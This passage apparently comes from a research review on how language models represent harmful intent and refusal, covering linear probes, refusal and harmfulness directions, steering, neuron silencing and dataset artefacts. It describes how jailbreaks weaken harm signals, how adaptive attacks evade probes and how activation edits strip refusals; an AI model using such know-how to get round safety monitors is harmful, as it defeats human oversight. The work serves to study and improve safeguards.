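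That may also explain an apparent conflict with Shah, Angeline and colleagues' *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025). They trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and data theft. When they removed a probe's direction and trained a new probe, accuracy stayed high. A trained probe's direction usually differs from the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, so removing it can leave those averages far apart. With only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts for each kind of harm, many different directions could also fit the training data.

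In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. Further training rotated the direction between the average safe and unsafe activations by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

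If the activations in both classes formed round clusters of equal size, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the best direction would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them. At 30 degrees, that would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The transferred probes on the reasoning models kept even more than this rule predicts.

In a more extreme case from the 12-model study, instruction tuning rotated Gemma-3's harmful-intent direction by 73 degrees. The rule predicts an AUROC of about 0.72 at that angle, but the base model's direction still reached 0.922 on the tuned model. Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, however, fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. The angle between two directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most harmful prompts when few false alarms are allowed.

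### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, which pairs safe questions with unsafe ones that share the same alarming words. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on types of question left out of their training data. The best text-only classifier reached 0.728, so on this dataset the activations held information that simple text features missed.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, and the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests and at most 3% of everyday instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so they were apparently responding in part to how harmful a request sounds.

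Shah and colleagues saw a larger drop in accuracy on new data. Their probes averaged about 90% on prompts like those in training, but the combined probes reached only 60% to 65% when distinguishing harmful requests in HarmBench from school mathematics problems.

A probe's threshold transfers to new datasets even less well than its ranking of prompts. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a threshold meant to flag 1% of one set of ordinary instructions flagged 26% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark.

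### How the signal changes with depth

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, fitted an LDA direction at every layer and measured its cosine similarity with the vector at the prompt's last token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine for harmful prompts was near zero up to about the eighth layer, rose steadily through the middle layers and ended at about 0.4 or higher. For harmless prompts, it fluctuated around zero or stayed flat. Cosine ignores vector length, so the growth in length of residual stream vectors can't explain the rise.

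An early layer can carry information about harm even when the cosine is near zero. Suppose harmful prompts have the vector (100, 1) and harmless ones (100, −1). Their cosines with the direction (0, 1) are about 0.01 and −0.01, but the sign separates them perfectly. In three of the four families in the 12-model study, probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.92 from the early layers onward. *NeuroBreak* (2025) found a clearer improvement with depth, from 76% accuracy in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. The cosine may therefore rise because the harm-related part becomes a larger share of the vector, rather than because the model starts to distinguish harmful prompts only in its middle layers.

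In the fourth family, Qwen2.5, unlike the other three, scores based on distance along a direction fell below 0.80 from layers 2 to 20, while the angle-based score stayed above 0.95. One possible reason is that distance along a direction also depends on vector length, so large variation in length could hide a small difference in angle. The angle-based method also learned a different direction, which could account for some of the gap.

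Mohammad and Bayazıt summarised each prompt's curve in seven numbers, including its final value and how consistently it rose, and trained a small classifier on them. Its F1 averaged 84.7 to 89.3 out of 100 across eight benchmarks, depending on the model. The curves for jailbreak prompts started to rise around layer 7 and rose on 83% of the steps between layers, while those for prompts about social stereotypes started to rise around layer 19 and rose on 58% of the steps.

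A forum study of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct found a different pattern for jailbreaks. Hoffend (2025) wrote 300 sets of three prompts: a base prompt, a variant meant to be more harmful or adversarial, and a harmless rewording of the base. At each of the model's 80 layers, he measured how much further the variant's vector was from the base prompt's than the rewording's was:

$$D = \cos(h_{\text{base}}, h_{\text{reworded}}) - \cos(h_{\text{base}}, h_{\text{variant}})$$

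This signal peaked at layers 75 to 77 for ordinary harmful variants and then fell by 6% to 13% before the output. For the 60 jailbreak variants, it peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51%. One interpretation is that the model detects the attack but late layers override the detection.

Hoffend warns that jailbreak prompts also have unusual structures, such as role-play or fake system tags, and may have higher perplexity. Either could change the curve, whether or not the prompt is harmful. He did not test harmless prompts with jailbreak-style formatting, so the experiment can't separate these effects from any effect of harmfulness.

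In the published jailbreak example, the base prompt already asks how to break into a car, and the variant adds a false system instruction to the same question. The signal therefore measures the effect of the added text rather than the request. If the late layers represented both prompts as the same harmful request, the signal would fall even though recognition of harm had not weakened.

### What jailbreaks do to perceived harmfulness

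Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured harmfulness more directly. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with mostly the same words, then took the difference between the mean activations of the two sets at the instruction's last token. Using 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak, they compared the activations' cosine similarity to this direction between plain requests and successful jailbreaks.

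Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks clearly lowered the cosine similarity at the end of the instruction in most of their seven chat models, though the effect was weak in MPT 7B. They interpret the drop as a sign that the model represents the prompt as less harmful.

However, the size of the drop in cosine did not clearly match how often an attack worked. Asking for a poem produced one of the largest drops but worked on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B and 30% in Qwen1.5 14B. One persona attack lowered the cosine less in the Qwen model but worked on 96% of requests. The researchers suggest that a model may detect a harmful request without refusing it, or that its training to follow instructions may override refusal.

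The cosine can also fall while the harm signal stays the same. Suppose a plain request has a harm component of 3 and other components with a combined length of 4, which gives a cosine of 0.6. If a jailbreak's extra text increases the other components to 9 and leaves the harm component at 3, the cosine falls to about 0.32. Reporting the harm component's length as well as the cosine would distinguish this dilution from real suppression. Interventions can test whether either one makes an attack succeed.

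*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* found that jailbreaks suppress certain attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, while others still carry information about harm. Whether a probe detects a jailbreak may therefore depend on where it reads the activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), probes performed about as well as fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks about weapons of mass destruction, but they were less accurate when they read fewer layers.

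Fixed attacks are easier for a probe to detect than attacks that adapt to it. The probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack.

### Probes that predict whether an attack succeeds

The probes described above were trained on labels that describe the prompt. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, 2025) instead trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 attack methods, ran them on five chat models, and used an automated grader to label each reply. The probes used only the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model wrote anything.

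When training and test data included the same attack methods, the probes' accuracy exceeded 80% in three models and reached at least 70% in the other two. The researchers then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy on the held-out methods was 41% to 64% in four of the models, depending on the type of probe, and accuracy on individual methods was often below chance. In the fifth model, Ministral 8B, which had no specific safety training, average accuracy stayed between 74% and 79%.

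Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks work through different features of the prompt. But a probe's accuracy depends on its threshold as well as on how it ranks attempts. If an unseen attack method shifts every score upward, accuracy can fall sharply even when successful attempts still score above failed ones. Reporting AUROC for each unseen method would show whether the probes no longer rank attempts correctly or only need a new threshold.

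Ball and colleagues found that different jailbreaks shift activations in similar directions, with average cosines of 0.49 to 0.66. Both this finding and the probe result can hold, because attacks can share an average shift and still succeed or fail for different reasons. Ball and colleagues measured the average shift that each type of attack causes, whereas the probes had to predict which individual attempts would succeed.

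### Detecting harm and predicting refusal

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, compared the two tasks on the same prompts. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in a plain and a jailbreak version, and scored them with a classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts by the model's attention patterns. A second model judged whether each reply was harmful.

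In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the jailbreak text raised the share of harmful replies from 5% to 27%, while the classifier's AUROC for detecting harmful requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Of the 100 harmful jailbreak prompts, 27 succeeded and 73 failed. The classifier scored the failed attack higher than the successful one in 78% of pairs (an AUROC of 0.220 for predicting success).

This reversal makes sense if recognising harm contributes to refusal, because attacks would then be likelier to succeed when the model's harm signal is weak. The score therefore carries some information about refusal, but a filter that blocks high scores will mostly block attacks that would have failed anyway. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the filter blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks and only 4 of the 27 successful ones.

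The activations did contain better information about success. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the outcomes, using the same internal features, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on new requests and 0.875 on unseen jailbreak styles. These styles were all templates applied to the same set of requests, which may be why the classifier transferred better than the probes Kirch and colleagues trained on a wider range of attacks.

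How closely harm detection matches refusal also depends on the model. Llama gave harmful replies to only 5 of the 100 plain harmful requests, so predicting failure for every request that a perfect harm detector flagged would have been right 95 times. The Mistral model in the same study gave harmful replies to 68%, so the same prediction would have been right only 32% of the time. On jailbreak prompts, Mistral's own harm score predicted success no better than chance (AUROC 0.470).

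## Interventions that test what causes a refusal

A probe can detect harmful intent in an activation even if the model never uses that activation. Researchers therefore test whether an activation contributes to a refusal by changing it while the model runs and comparing the reply with the unaltered model's reply. The prompt is the same in both runs, so differences in prompt length, topic or wording can't explain a change in the reply, as they could if researchers compared harmful prompts with harmless ones.

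If an intervention removes a refusal by damaging the model so that it writes nonsense, the result reveals little about refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) added vectors to the activations of Gemma-2-9B-it and got coherent replies at one layer, but a similar intervention nearer the output made every reply degenerate.

An added vector can also change the model's confidence. A vector in directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero can raise entropy without changing the most likely token, as an entropy neuron does. A model that samples its tokens will then produce unlikely openings more often, including ones that comply with the request.

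The usual control is to repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same length. This also helps separate the effect of size from the effect of direction, because a random vector usually increases the length of the residual stream activation but points in a different direction from the vector being tested.

### From one refusal direction to several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in chat models. According to *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), adding the direction made models refuse even harmless requests, and suppressing it reduced refusals of harmful ones. This showed that the direction affects behaviour. But the direction was found by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it could represent harm, the act of refusing, or both.

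Later work found more than one such direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 sets of prompts that models should decline. Some prompts were unsafe, while others were incomplete or asked for something the model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly orthogonal.

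Steering along any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The researchers used 200 prompts, divided equally between harmful and harmless ones that the model had refused or answered. Stronger steering increased refusals on both harmful and harmless prompts, but didn't make the model better at telling them apart. Overlap between the directions could explain part of the similarity, since with a cosine of 0.5, a push of 10 along one direction is also a push of 5 along the other.

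The directions differed more in the wording they produced, such as a policy-based refusal or a request for missing details. Removing the safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unsupported and similar requests, so refusals of those requests depend partly on something other than the safety direction.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* likewise changed the vocabulary of Gemma's refusals while the refusal rate stayed above 80%. When asked to reveal its safety guidelines, the unaltered model introduced itself as an AI assistant, whereas the steered model said it could not fulfil the request.

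Steering may sometimes work only by changing the first word of the reply. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested this on questions that a model had answered wrongly. Steering along a probe's direction turned 30% of the answers into refusals, compared with 37% when the reply was forced to begin with "As" and 27% when it was forced to begin with "No". Each method was tested on only 30 questions, so the true rates could still differ (the uncertainty range for steering is roughly 17% to 48%). But the similar results suggest that a steering vector can cause refusals without representing a reason to refuse.

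### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the refusal direction represents harm. They had noticed that a refusal can depend on the template tokens after the user's instruction, even though the model has already processed the whole request by then. So they compared activations at the instruction's last token with activations at the last token before the reply.

At each position, the researchers built one reference cluster from harmful prompts that the model refused and another from harmless prompts that it answered. Harm and refusal always occur together in these clusters, so the researchers then took harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused, and checked which cluster each was closer to.

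| Prompt | Closer cluster at the instruction's last token | Closer cluster at the last token before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the prompt was harmful, while those just before the reply grouped by whether the model refused. The grouping by refusal is unsurprising, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from that position. The grouping by harmfulness shows that refusal alone can't explain why harmful prompts cluster together, though shared wording among them still could.

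The researchers next computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, both taken at the instruction's last token. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish the two. Yet the cosine between them was about 0.1 in Llama 2, so moving the activation by 10 along one direction moves it by only about 1 along the other.

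Zhao and colleagues designed a task to tell the directions apart, in which recognising harm and using refusal words lead to opposite answers. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They illustrate the results with requests about making a cake and making a bomb.

| Request | Unaltered answer | Change to activations | New answer |
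|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Reverse the harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

The first row is the strongest evidence for a separate harmfulness direction. The model answered that the harmless request could cause harm, whereas a direction that merely promoted refusal words would have left the answer at "No". A direction for dangerous-sounding topics might produce the same answer, so the test is stronger evidence that the direction differs from refusal than that it represents harm.

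The unchanged "No" in the second row is ambiguous. The researchers interpret it as a sign that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement intact, but "No" is also the kind of word the direction promotes. The last row helps to explain the result, because adding the refusal direction is unlikely to make a bomb request seem harmless. The direction probably makes negative words more likely whatever the question is.

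For jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal fell overall, but the harmfulness signal remained strong for some of them. The team used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard, which was 75% accurate on prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2 through persuasion. Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier, was 17.8% accurate on the same prompts. Other attacks may weaken both signals, since *HARC* describes jailbreaks that suppress both directions before the reply begins.

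### What attention and feed-forward blocks contribute

If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, some part of the network must turn the first into the second. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) examined the updates that attention and feed-forward (MLP) blocks add to the residual stream. They compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to their instruction-tuned versions.

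They measured three quantities. The first is how well a linear probe separates harmful from harmless prompts using a single block's update. The second, the Refusal Evidence Score, measures how strongly a residual stream vector $h$ favours a set $R$ of refusal-related tokens over a set $C$ of compliance-related ones:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \frac{\sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}}$$

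Here $z(h)$ are the logits from applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix to $h$. The third quantity, the Refusal Writing Score, is the change in this evidence when a block adds its update. If the refusal and compliance tokens each have a total probability of 0.3 before an update, and the refusal total rises to 0.6 while the compliance total stays at 0.3, the evidence rises from 0 to 0.69, so the writing score is 0.69. The researchers subtracted the average score on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones to find which blocks increase the evidence for refusal specifically in response to harmful prompts.

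Averaged over layers, harm was easier to read from attention updates than from MLP updates in all 36 models. In all 18 instruction-tuned models, however, MLP blocks contributed more harm-specific refusal evidence than attention did. Tuning increased this MLP contribution in every pair of untuned and tuned models and shifted it toward the output, with the median share from the last quarter of the network rising from 23% to 64%. Tuning did not systematically improve how well probes read harm, which suggests that it mainly changes how the model uses information it already has.

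Part of attention's advantage comes from where the team measured. In the instruction-tuned models, they used the position just before the answer, where the chat template often puts the same token in every prompt. Only attention can bring information about the request to that position, so attention updates must differ between prompts before MLP updates can. The early advantage therefore doesn't show that attention blocks detect harmful requests on their own, since MLP blocks at earlier positions may have contributed.

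The comparison between base and tuned models also confounded training with token position, because the team measured base models at the last input token. When they used the same input and position for both models in six pairs, MLP writing still increased in all six, although its distribution across layers varied.

In six Qwen reasoning models, harm remained readable from the activations during reasoning, but the MLP blocks contributed only weakly to the refusal signal until the answer was about to begin. At that point, their total contribution across layers jumped to a median of 16.8. With reasoning switched off, the median at the same point was 13.9 for MLP blocks and −1.5 for attention.

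To test whether attention blocks act on refusal through later MLP blocks, the researchers copied attention updates from a harmful prompt into the model's run on a matched harmless one, and vice versa. They then repeated the copying while restoring the original updates of some later MLP blocks. If attention acts through those blocks, restoring their updates should undo much of the change caused by the copying. The table shows how much it undid, compared with restoring the same number of randomly chosen later MLP blocks.

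| Model | Updates copied from | Change undone, selected MLP blocks | Change undone, random later MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful prompt | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful prompt | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmless prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Gemma4-12B | Harmful prompt | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma4-12B | Harmless prompt | 87% | 84% |

Copying from harmful prompts also changed the replies. In Gemma4-12B, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 14 to 58 in 100, and restoring the selected MLP blocks brought them back to 16. In Qwen3-8B, refusals rose from 11 to 39 in 100 and fell to 14 after the restoration. But Qwen3.5-9B refused 29 harmless requests both before and after the copying, and restoring MLP blocks undid only 11% to 19% of the change in refusal evidence.

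These results support a general role for later MLP blocks but don't identify particular ones. Restored updates come from the original run, so they would push the output back toward that run's answer or refusal whichever blocks were restored. In Gemma, restoring random blocks worked almost as well as restoring selected ones. In a separate test on new prompts, Weng and colleagues restored either MLP or attention updates at the same later layers. MLP updates undid 27% to 83% of the change, while attention updates undid at most 19% and sometimes increased it. This is better evidence that the two kinds of block differ, though in Llama the MLP figure was only 27%.

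The measurements also help reconcile different accounts of jailbreaks. One attack, which rewrites requests to disguise them, left both harm recognition and refusal writing weak. This is consistent with Ball and colleagues' view that jailbreaks make a prompt seem less harmful. Under two other attacks, harm recognition was stronger than under the first, but there was still little refusal writing, which fits Zhao and colleagues' account.

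### Is refusal partly a signal of uncertainty?

Models also decline questions they can't answer, such as those with a false premise. If the same direction controls both these refusals and refusals of harmful prompts, the "refusal direction" might partly represent uncertainty.

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared abstention with refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The researchers computed directions from answerable and unanswerable questions in three datasets, which covered missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics and false premises. The cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, and the researchers extracted their main shared component as an abstention direction.

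Adding the vector made the models decline 78% to 100% of the answerable questions they had previously answered in these three datasets, and 88% to 93% in a fourth. Adding a random vector of the same length made them decline at most 13% in the first three, so the vector's direction mattered far more than its length.

The abstention direction's cosine with the refusal direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, depending on the model, so between 6% and 46% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Steering along the two directions also produced different replies. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama replied under abstention steering that there was no record of any such person, and under refusal steering that it couldn't provide information on that. Among valid replies, 87% to 96% of those under abstention steering cited a lack of knowledge or a faulty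 question, while at least 96% of those under refusal steering cited safety.

Despite these differences, reversing the abstention direction also weakened safety refusals. The models answered 72% to 100% of harmful prompts, almost all of which they had previously refused. A random vector had almost no effect. Lim and colleagues excluded garbled replies from these counts, so incoherent output can't explain the result.

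The overlap with the refusal direction accounts for only part of the effect. Removing the overlap weakened the effect substantially in Qwen and Gemma but barely changed it in Llama (from 88% to 87%). Later layers may therefore connect abstention with refusal even where the two directions differ.

The random control is less reassuring for abstention itself. Across five models, reversing the abstention direction left 7% to 22% of justified abstentions in place, but a random vector of the same size left only 58% to 82%. A general disturbance can therefore remove many abstentions. The team used only one random vector per model, so the size of this effect may depend on which vector they drew.

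Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used more carefully matched prompts and found a closer match between the directions for the two kinds of refusal. Each of their 213 sets contained four prompts with the same topic and format: a request that models decline for lack of knowledge, one that they decline for safety, and an answerable version of each. The two refusal directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models.

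These cosines come from the layer where the directions agreed most, whereas Lim and colleagues used the layer where abstention steering worked best. Son and colleagues also kept only sets in which every model declined both requests and answered both controls. Similar opening words in the two kinds of refusal could make the directions more similar at the last token of the prompt. Some requests in the knowledge group, such as one for a fictional person's phone number, may also raise privacy concerns.

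The two kinds of refusal do not appear to be interchangeable. Probes trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

Neither study shows that the refusal direction tracks token entropy. A model can be very uncertain about a fact and still assign a very high probability to starting its reply with "I don't know". In the Caesar example, steering made Llama deny something true, and Lim and colleagues found that the abstention direction also caused needless abstention in open-ended conversation. That direction may represent a general tendency to withhold an answer rather than uncertainty.

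### A few neurons or many layers?

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) altered just 0.1% of MLP activations in eight Llama and Qwen models. Their refusal rates fell by 36% to 98%, and their replies remained coherent. However, scores on a rubric for how far replies comply with harmful requests rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models. Many replies apparently lost their refusal wording without becoming much more harmful.

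*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) estimates how much each neuron contributes to the gap between the average logits of refusal openings and compliant openings. In Qwen3-4B, silencing the top 50 of 350,208 neurons shrank the gap by 64%, while silencing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%.

The researchers conclude that the 50 neurons control which refusal template the model uses, not whether it refuses. On 520 harmful requests, silencing them changed the format of 80% of the replies. In 57% of cases, a stock refusal became a warning that the request was illegal or unethical, and another 18% became hedged or unclear. Only three replies complied, all with disclaimers. On 17 prompts about suicide, seven replies went from unclear to a refusal, although silencing the neurons would be expected to reduce refusals if they simply triggered them.

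Two other results in the same study fit this conclusion less well. In a test on 16 prompts, silencing the same number of neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals (86%) into what the researchers counted as compliance, compared with 0.6% in the larger test. The small test limited replies to 60 tokens and may have counted warnings as compliance, whereas the larger one put them in a separate category. Also, copying the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tested. The neurons can therefore start a refusal, even though the model usually avoids giving harmful help without them.

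The model still gave warnings when the researchers silenced 500 neurons, which suggests that other parts of the network also help it avoid harmful answers. Liu, Li and Wu attribute the warnings to knowledge from pretraining that the residual stream carries past the silenced neurons. That explanation would fit Weng and colleagues' finding that many different sets of later MLP blocks can influence refusal.

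The effect is also more concentrated in some models than in others. In one comparison, silencing 50 neurons reduced the logit gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers attribute the Gemma-2-9B result to an extra normalisation step after the MLP block. In Llama-3.2-3B, silencing many more neurons ended every refusal but degraded about half the replies, so that result may reflect damage to the model as much as a loss of refusal.

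### Which interventions recorded entropy?

These activation experiments mainly measure refusal rates, reply wording, invalid outputs and gaps between refusal and compliance tokens. None of these measurements gives the entropy of the model's prediction. For example, the Refusal Evidence Score is 0.69 when refusal tokens have a total probability of 0.6 and compliance tokens 0.3, and also when the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01 and the other 97% is spread over thousands of tokens.

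A change in confidence can also look like a change in refusal. Shrinking every logit to 36% of its former size would produce the same 64% fall in the logit gap as was seen in Qwen3-4B. But it wouldn't change which token is most likely, and replies changed even when the model always chose the most likely token, so reduced confidence can't be the whole effect. Weng and colleagues addressed a similar problem by comparing refusal tokens with 16 matched sets of other tokens. Before tuning, MLP blocks added 1.1 times as much evidence for refusal tokens as for the typical control set. After tuning, they added 4.2 times as much, so the increase was not just a general sharpening of predictions.

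Asvin G. and Lindsey recorded output entropy when they steered Llama-3.1-70B along surprisal, but they were studying predictability, not refusal. For refusals, the entropy measurements come from experiments that changed training instead of activations. Shen and colleagues found that rewarding low-entropy replies increased refusals of jailbreaks. Kim and Kim found that stock refusals in the training data lowered entropy at the first token of the reply.

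Kim and Kim also moved the stock refusal in the training replies from the first sentence to the last. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts from 39% to 60%, while its compliance with AdvBench's plainly harmful requests stayed at 2%.

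## Audits that trace safety signals to wording and punctuation

Besides predictability, harmful and harmless prompts can differ in surface properties such as vocabulary, sentence form or a single full stop. A direction computed from their activations can also reflect these differences, which account for most of the apparent harm signal in some experiments.

### A punctuation mark that nearly separates two datasets

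Many studies take their harmful prompts from AdvBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, the 12-model probe study, Llorente-Saguer reports that all AdvBench prompts end in a punctuation mark, compared with 0.1% of Alpaca instructions. A classifier that uses only this feature has an AUROC above 0.99. For any yes-or-no feature that a share $p$ of harmful prompts and a share $q$ of harmless prompts have,

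$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2}$$

With $p = 1$ and $q = 0.001$, that gives 0.9995.

The study may have reversed which of the two datasets has final punctuation. In one public copy of AdvBench, none of the first 100 requests has it. In *alpaca cleaned*, a public copy of the Alpaca version that the study used, the first two instructions are "Give three tips for staying healthy." and "What are the three primary colors?" Punctuation may also differ between copies. The control works either way, because Llorente-Saguer stripped final punctuation from every prompt before measuring activations.

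Comparisons of activation size, however, depend on which set of prompts has the full stops. LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at the first full stop, which is also the last token of a one-sentence prompt without a chat template. If the harmful prompts had the full stops, their last-token vectors could therefore appear 200 times as long as those of the harmless prompts. Having the full stops in the harmless set instead would reverse the result.

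Removing punctuation leaves other differences in form. Of the same 100 AdvBench requests, 66 begin with "Write", "Create", "Provide" or "Develop", and none is a question. A probe trained to separate them from a mixture of questions and instructions could do so by detecting the opening verb.

### When the last token explains the harm score

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that the last token of a prompt can determine almost all of the prompt's score on a harm direction. They studied 75 pretraining runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, three on each of 25 datasets. The three runs on each dataset differed only in random seed, and all the models then received the same safety training.

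For each run, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for 256 harmless Alpaca instructions from the average for 256 harmful instructions from AdvBench and two other datasets. They measured activations at the instruction's last token, where Zhao and colleagues had found the harmfulness direction. They then scored test prompts by how far their activations extended along the computed direction.

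To measure how much the last token matters, they grouped the scores by that token and calculated eta-squared, the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_k n_k(\bar{x}_k - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of prompt $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average over all prompts, and $\bar{x}_k$ is the average over the $n_k$ prompts that end in token $k$. Suppose two prompts ending in a full stop score 1 and 3, and two ending in "people" score 9 and 11. The overall average is 6, the group averages are 2 and 10, and $\eta^2$ is 64/68, or 0.94. The last token alone would then be enough to predict each score to within 1 point.

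In 71 of the 75 runs, $\eta^2$ was between 0.97 and 0.99, so the text before the final token hardly affected the score. $\eta^2$ can be too high when many of the final tokens appear in only one prompt, because a group of one always matches its own average. But $\eta^2$ was only 0.03 to 0.05 in the other four runs, so this inflation must be small.

A likely reason is that 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. Suppose that ending in a word rather than punctuation shifts the last-token vector by $a$ on average, and that harm shifts it by $b$. The difference between the two averages is then

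$$\mu_H - \mu_B = (0.84 - 0.19)\,a + b = 0.65\,a + b$$

If $a$ and $b$ are at right angles and have lengths 100 and 5, the ending contributes a component of length 65 to the direction, and harm contributes one of length 5. Harm then makes up about 0.6% of the direction's squared length. Repeating the experiment with matched endings would test this explanation.

The four exceptional runs came from four different training datasets. In each case, the other two runs on the same data had the usual high $\eta^2$, so neither the data nor the safety training can explain the exception. Chang and colleagues don't know what the harm direction captures in these four runs. One untested possibility is that the other 71 runs have massive activations at punctuation marks that these four lack, since models are known to differ in this way.

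The last token also made independent runs appear to agree about harm. Harm scores from two runs on the same data correlated at 0.99 across prompts when both runs had a high $\eta^2$, but at only 0.13 to 0.18 when one was an exceptional run. Repeating a measurement on more models therefore doesn't remove an artefact that comes from the prompts.

To remove the token's effect, the researchers subtracted the average score for prompts with the same last token from each prompt's score. In the 21 datasets without an exceptional run, the average correlation between runs fell from about 0.99 to 0.74. The harm direction therefore contains other information that independent runs share, which could be harm or other features of the wording.

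The instruction's last token also explained 19% to 57% of the variance in refusal-direction scores measured at the last token before the reply. Reading activations at the template marker therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Some of this variance may come from the jailbreak wrappers, because prompts with the same wrapper can end in the same token.

However, the last token doesn't explain the refusal direction's link with behaviour. Chang and colleagues compared models from different runs on the same data and checked whether the one with the higher refusal score on a prompt also refused it more often. The differences in score and refusal rate had a correlation of 0.575, and 0.580 after they removed the last token's effect from both. For the harm direction, the correlation never exceeded 0.14 in absolute value.

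### High scores from an untrained network

Testing an untrained network is another way to check for an artefact. In an informal forum study, researchers examined Olmo 3 7B at 39 checkpoints, from its random starting weights to the final chat model. At each one, they computed difference-in-means directions from Alpaca instructions and seven categories of harmful prompts in the BeaverTails dataset. On new prompts from the same datasets, the directions already had an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher near initialisation, before the model could have learned what harm is.

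An untrained network can separate the prompts because it still assigns a different vector to each token. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles, so different words remain distinguishable. Suppose that an activation is simply the average of a prompt's token vectors. If $f_x$ is the fraction of the prompt's tokens that are $x$, and $e_x$ is that token's random vector, then a direction $w$ gives the prompt a score of

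$$w \cdot h = \sum_x f_x\,(w \cdot e_x)$$

This is a weighted word count. If "steal" occurs mainly in the harmful training prompts, the difference between the two averages gives the word a positive weight, even though the untrained network does not encode its meaning. The same can happen when a researcher reads only the last token's vector. Untrained attention gives roughly equal weight to all earlier tokens, so that vector contains a rough average of the prompt.

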